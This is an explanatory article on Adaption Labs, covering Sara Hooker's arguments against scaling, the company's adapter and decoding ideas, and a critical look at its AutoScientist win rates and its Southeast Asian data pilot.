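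## What is Adaption Labs building, and what has it shown?

Adaption Labs wants to build AI that learns from use and adapts to each task without retraining. By late 2026 it was offering tools that improve training data and automate fine-tuning. These tools still rely on the kind of training the founders hoped to avoid.

### Launch and funding

Hooker and Roy announced the company in October 2025 to recruit more widely. Hooker leads it and Roy is chief technology officer. At first she would not discuss their methods, or even confirm that they used large language models, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*. Investors who had seen the company's pitch said it had been in talks to raise $20 million to $40 million.

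Adaption raised more than that, announcing a $50 million seed round, a start-up's first large investment, on 4 February 2026. Emergence Capital led the round, and Mozilla Ventures, Fifty Years, Threshold Ventures, Alpha Intelligence Capital, E14 Fund and Neo also invested. The company declined to tell Kahn its valuation. It planned to hire researchers and engineers, along with designers who could develop alternatives to the usual chat box.

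Adaption does not appear to have raised money since. In November 2026, its profile on the recruitment site Simplify still listed one funding round and 11 to 50 employees. Hugo Larochelle, the scientific director of Mila, joined in July as scientific lead, but only in an advisory role.

### Hooker's case against scaling

Hooker's argument starts with the history of computing. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), written at Google, she argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

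Neural networks are her main example. In the 1960s, researchers first worked out backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight contributes to an error. By the end of the 1980s, they had most of the other parts of modern deep learning. But training a network means multiplying large matrices. The processors of the time handled instructions one after another and had limited bandwidth to memory, so networks with many layers were impractical. Most AI researchers worked instead on systems of logical rules, which suited the popular programming languages Lisp and Prolog.

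In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), video game chips that perform many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks the lottery has continued. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. The success of today's models therefore doesn't prove that their design is best. Hooker concedes that this is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Adaption itself still works with GPUs, and Hooker told Kahn that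 Roy's skill at making them run fast was important to the company.

She turned to scaling in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay on laws that regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. She developed the argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Both essays cite small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters also rose in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%.

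Hooker gives several reasons. Developers now remove duplicates and poor examples from their data, and they improve models after initial training by teaching them to follow instructions or reason in steps. She also considers large networks wasteful. Training minimizes the average error, so a network learns common patterns early but needs far more training or capacity to learn rare ones, and much of the benefit of extra size goes to those rare cases. In *The Days of Monolithic AI are Over*, Adaption turns this into a sales argument, complaining that the big companies optimize their models for average use and neglect unusual languages, industries and tasks.

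Her other target is scaling laws, the formulas that laboratories use to predict what a larger training run will achieve. A simple version is:

error = minimum error + a × C^(−b)

*C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computation would reduce the avoidable part of the error by about 11%. The law itself implies diminishing returns, because the next 11% reduction would take another tenfold increase. The error in the formula measures how well a model predicts text, but Hooker objects that it is a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her describing the results on actual tasks as "murky or inconsistent".

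The examples of small models beating larger ones are weaker than they look because they compare models from different generations. Llama-3 8B is newer than Falcon 180B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Meta released alongside it did better still. The small model was also trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama-3 8B and 38 × 10²³ for Falcon. So the smaller model has 22 times fewer parameters but took only about five times less computation to train. That is still a large reduction, though part of it came from scaling up the data.

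Small models also learn through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes training examples for a smaller "student". Hooker lists distillation among the improvements that make up for a model's smaller size, and cites the Aya 23 paper as an example. Some of these students would be worse if the large models had never been trained.

### The evidence from 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often human judges find AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

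In October 2025, Hooker told TechCrunch that simply scaling models had not produced intelligence "able to navigate or interact with the world". Thirteen months later, a model from one of the large laboratories could do a substantial share of paid freelance work, which is awkward for her.

The scores don't show how much of the gain came from size, though. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in parameter count, data, training methods and computation per answer. If the combined effect were equivalent to eight times as much computation, it could have come entirely from a larger training run or from a doubling in each of three factors (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Anthropic ran Fable at high effort, a setting that allows more work on each task, so some of the improvement may not have come from training. To separate the causes, a laboratory would have to train the old design at the new size and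 the new design at the old size, then give both the same computation per answer. The index compares finished products, as do Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones.

A pause in model growth also doesn't prove that size has stopped helping. GPT-5 used less computation in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than the model before it, according to the newsletter Transformer. The newsletter attributes this to the time it takes to build data centres and to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, both of which may be temporary reasons. Better methods also depend partly on computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that researchers need it for the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

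Part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. Hooker treats reasoning at the time of use as an alternative to scaling, while many people at the large laboratories see it as the next thing to scale. Her narrower claim, that parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do, holds up well. Her broader claim, that the industry's approach is nearing its limits, looks weaker than it did when she founded the company.

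Emergence Capital's *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Emergence has invested in Adaption and has an interest in the argument, but training larger models can become too expensive for most organizations even if the models keep improving. A cheaper way to adapt existing models would be valuable either way.

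### Adapting a model without retraining it

Hooker compares adaptation to walking more carefully past a table after stubbing a toe on it. Reinforcement learning usually stops when training ends, so a model keeps making the same mistakes while customers are using it.

Adaption divides its work into three parts, which closely match the alternatives to scaling that Hooker proposes in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. In February 2026 she described them to Kahn as follows:

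- *Adaptive data*: the system generates or reshapes the data it needs for a problem, so that it depends less on a large fixed dataset.
- *Adaptive intelligence*: the system spends more computation on hard problems and less on easy ones.
- *Adaptive interfaces*: the system learns from the way people use it.

Adaption has since loosened the second description. By August, it defined adaptive intelligence as models built for any industry or language, which could include ordinary fine-tuning.

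The more ambitious idea is what the company calls gradient-free learning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, updates each weight with this formula:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the error rises as the weight increases. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (w − 1)². If *w* is 3, the error is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6, and the error falls to 2.56. Training a real model adjusts billions of weights this way at once. Because the same weights serve many purposes, training on a new task can damage performance on an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

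Hooker's alternative is to leave the main weights alone and change the model's behaviour while it answers. She mentioned two ways of doing this to Kahn. One is to keep a collection of adapters, small add-ons trained separately on small datasets, and let the system choose among them for each question. In one common design, the adapter adds a correction to the output of a layer:

output = W × input + Bₖ × Aₖ × input

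*W* is the original weight matrix, which stays fixed, and *Aₖ* and *Bₖ* are two thin matrices that belong to adapter *k*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter with an inner width of eight has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The model could use one adapter for a legal question and another for a question in Khmer. Adaption has not said that it uses this design. Developers normally train adapters by gradient descent too, so the method avoids gradients only during use.

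The other way, dynamic decoding, changes how the system picks its words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The system can multiply each probability by a number that suits the task and then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × mᵢ / Σⱼ (pⱼ × mⱼ)

Suppose a clinic prefers formal language, and the model is about to complete the sentence "The patient needs a …". To keep the example small, it has only three words to choose from:

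| Next word | Original probability | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shot | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20.8% |
| jab | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 12.5% |
| vaccination | 20% | 4 | 0.80 | 66.7% |

The products add up to 1.20, so dividing each by 1.20 gives the last column. "Vaccination" goes from the least likely word to the most likely without any change to the weights.

This works well for style and for word choices to which the model already gives a reasonable probability. It helps less with knowledge the model lacks, because if the right word starts with a probability of one in a million, multiplying that by four still leaves it very unlikely. The system also needs a source for the multipliers, such as a set of rules, a second model or a record of users' corrections. If it discards them after each answer, it has adapted without learning, because continual learning needs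 some kind of lasting memory, even if that memory is stored outside the main weights.

Hooker argues that computation when a model is used gives better value than pretraining. That depends on how many answers the model gives, because a company pays for training once but for extra computation with every answer. If it avoids $1 million of fine-tuning and pays an extra tenth of a cent per answer, it saves money until its billionth answer. If the fine-tuning would have cost $1,000, it saves money only until its millionth.

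### AutoScientist

Adaption's best-known product, AutoScientist, makes fine-tuning easier instead of replacing it. Released in May 2026, it adjusts a model's training data together with training settings such as the step size in gradient descent. It trains a model, measures the result against the customer's goal, revises the data and settings, and repeats until the results level off. Adaption said this could shorten the work from weeks to hours and let non-specialists customize a model.

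The company tested AutoScientist against its own research staff, according to press reports that Simplify reproduces. The staff chose settings based on the model, dataset and subject. AutoScientist received the same information and could also refine its choices using records from earlier runs. The tests covered eight fields, with datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples. The win rate averaged 48% with the staff's settings and 64% with AutoScientist's.

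That is a gain of 16 percentage points, or 33% of the starting figure. Adaption reports a relative gain of 35%. The difference could come from rounding, since a rise from 47.6% to 64.3% would be 35%, or from averaging the gains from separate experiments.

What these win rates mean depends on what the models were compared against. A user who entered an AutoScientist challenge defines the win rate as the share of test items on which the adapted model beats the same model before fine-tuning. The definition appears in a model description on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models. If Adaption's comparison used this measure and ties were rare, the staff's 48% means that their fine-tuning made the models slightly worse. AutoScientist's 64% would then be an improvement over the original models, but the staff's result would be easy to beat. Fine-tuning can easily make a model worse,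 so the staff's score is believable.

AutoScientist also had more chances, because it could learn from one run before choosing the next. The reports don't mention a similar opportunity for the staff. The comparison is a fair test of the product, since a customer would benefit from the repeated attempts, but it doesn't show that AutoScientist has better judgement than an experienced researcher. Unless the final test uses new questions, repeated attempts can also inflate the best score by luck, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

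There is little outside evidence. The challenge entry on FriendliAI is a model that reads software changes and recommends what to do about them, apparently for blockchain projects. Its developer started with 1,002 real examples, and the adapted dataset had 27,965. After five rounds, the best version had a win rate of 52.56% against the base model. The developer called this "modest but real". That may be right, but a margin this small would need about 1,500 comparisons to make chance an unlikely explanation, and more if the developer chose the best version on the same test. One entry also cannot refute an average over eight fields. Simplify lists the lack of independent validation among the company's risks.

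So far, AutoScientist doesn't fit well with the aim of adapting without retraining. Mozilla Ventures' *Adaption aims big with AutoScientist*, which reproduces TechCrunch's report, describes the product as "an automated approach to conventional fine-tuning". It saves people's time, but each customized model still goes through training, often more than once. AutoScientist could eventually produce the adapters that a more flexible system would choose from, and Adaption said at the launch that it would work on faster forms of adaptation that might not need conventional training. But the cheaper AutoScientist makes fine-tuning, the less reason customers will have to pay for an alternative.

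Hooker judges Adaption's progress by whether users can stop adjusting their prompts, rather than by benchmark scores, according to TBPN Digest's *Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raises $50M to build AI that learns continuously* (2026). But Adaption has mostly promoted AutoScientist with win rates and hours saved, neither of which measures whether users can stop adjusting their prompts.

### Data tools and the Singapore pilot

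Adaption's data work is further along. Its Adaptive Data platform rewrites and expands training datasets, and supported 242 languages by late 2026. The largest published trial was with AI Singapore, a national programme that develops the SEA-LION open models for Southeast Asian languages.

Adaption announced the results in August 2026. Within a month, its software had revised about a million training examples in seven languages and created about 750,000 more in Singapore Tamil, Singapore Malay, Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The new examples were adaptations rather than direct translations. For example, one Thai prompt, a request for a joke about an asteroid, relied on Thai wordplay, so the software replaced it with a conversation between two asteroids in colloquial Singapore Tamil. The Aya project had used volunteers to add this kind of local detail to a dataset.

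Adaption compared its speed with manual work, saying two visiting scholars would need two weeks to adapt and check three test sets totaling about 1,200 rows. The comparison is not quite like for like. Test sets need careful checking because every later result depends on them, and a person cannot check 750,000 examples to the same standard in a month. By Adaption's count, AutoScientist also saved AI Singapore's engineers 56 hours, or about seven working days, on training settings. In its announcement, Adaption measured the pilot by examples, data quality and hours. A stronger result would be a SEA-LION model that did better on independent tests after training on the new data.

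Another example from the pilot seems at odds with Hooker's wish to end prompt engineering. A Thai prompt asked for "10 words" on the benefits of renewable energy, which Adaption considered ambiguous. Its software rewrote the prompt to request a numbered list of ten sentences and supplied a fuller answer. This gives the model a clearer example to learn from, but users will still write vague prompts, and a model trained mainly on clear ones may see too few vague ones to learn to interpret them.

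In September 2026 Adaption added Invent a Dataset, which writes training data without needing existing examples. A customer chooses a subject and describes the behaviour a model should learn. The system can produce prompts with answers, or pairs of good and bad answers for teaching a model which to prefer. Customers have to generate the data on Adaption's platform and pay by usage, but they can download it and use it anywhere, or pass it directly to AutoScientist. Using the two tools together could help organizations that have a clear task but no data. It also makes outside checks more important, because a customer who starts with no real examples has nothing to compare the generated ones with.
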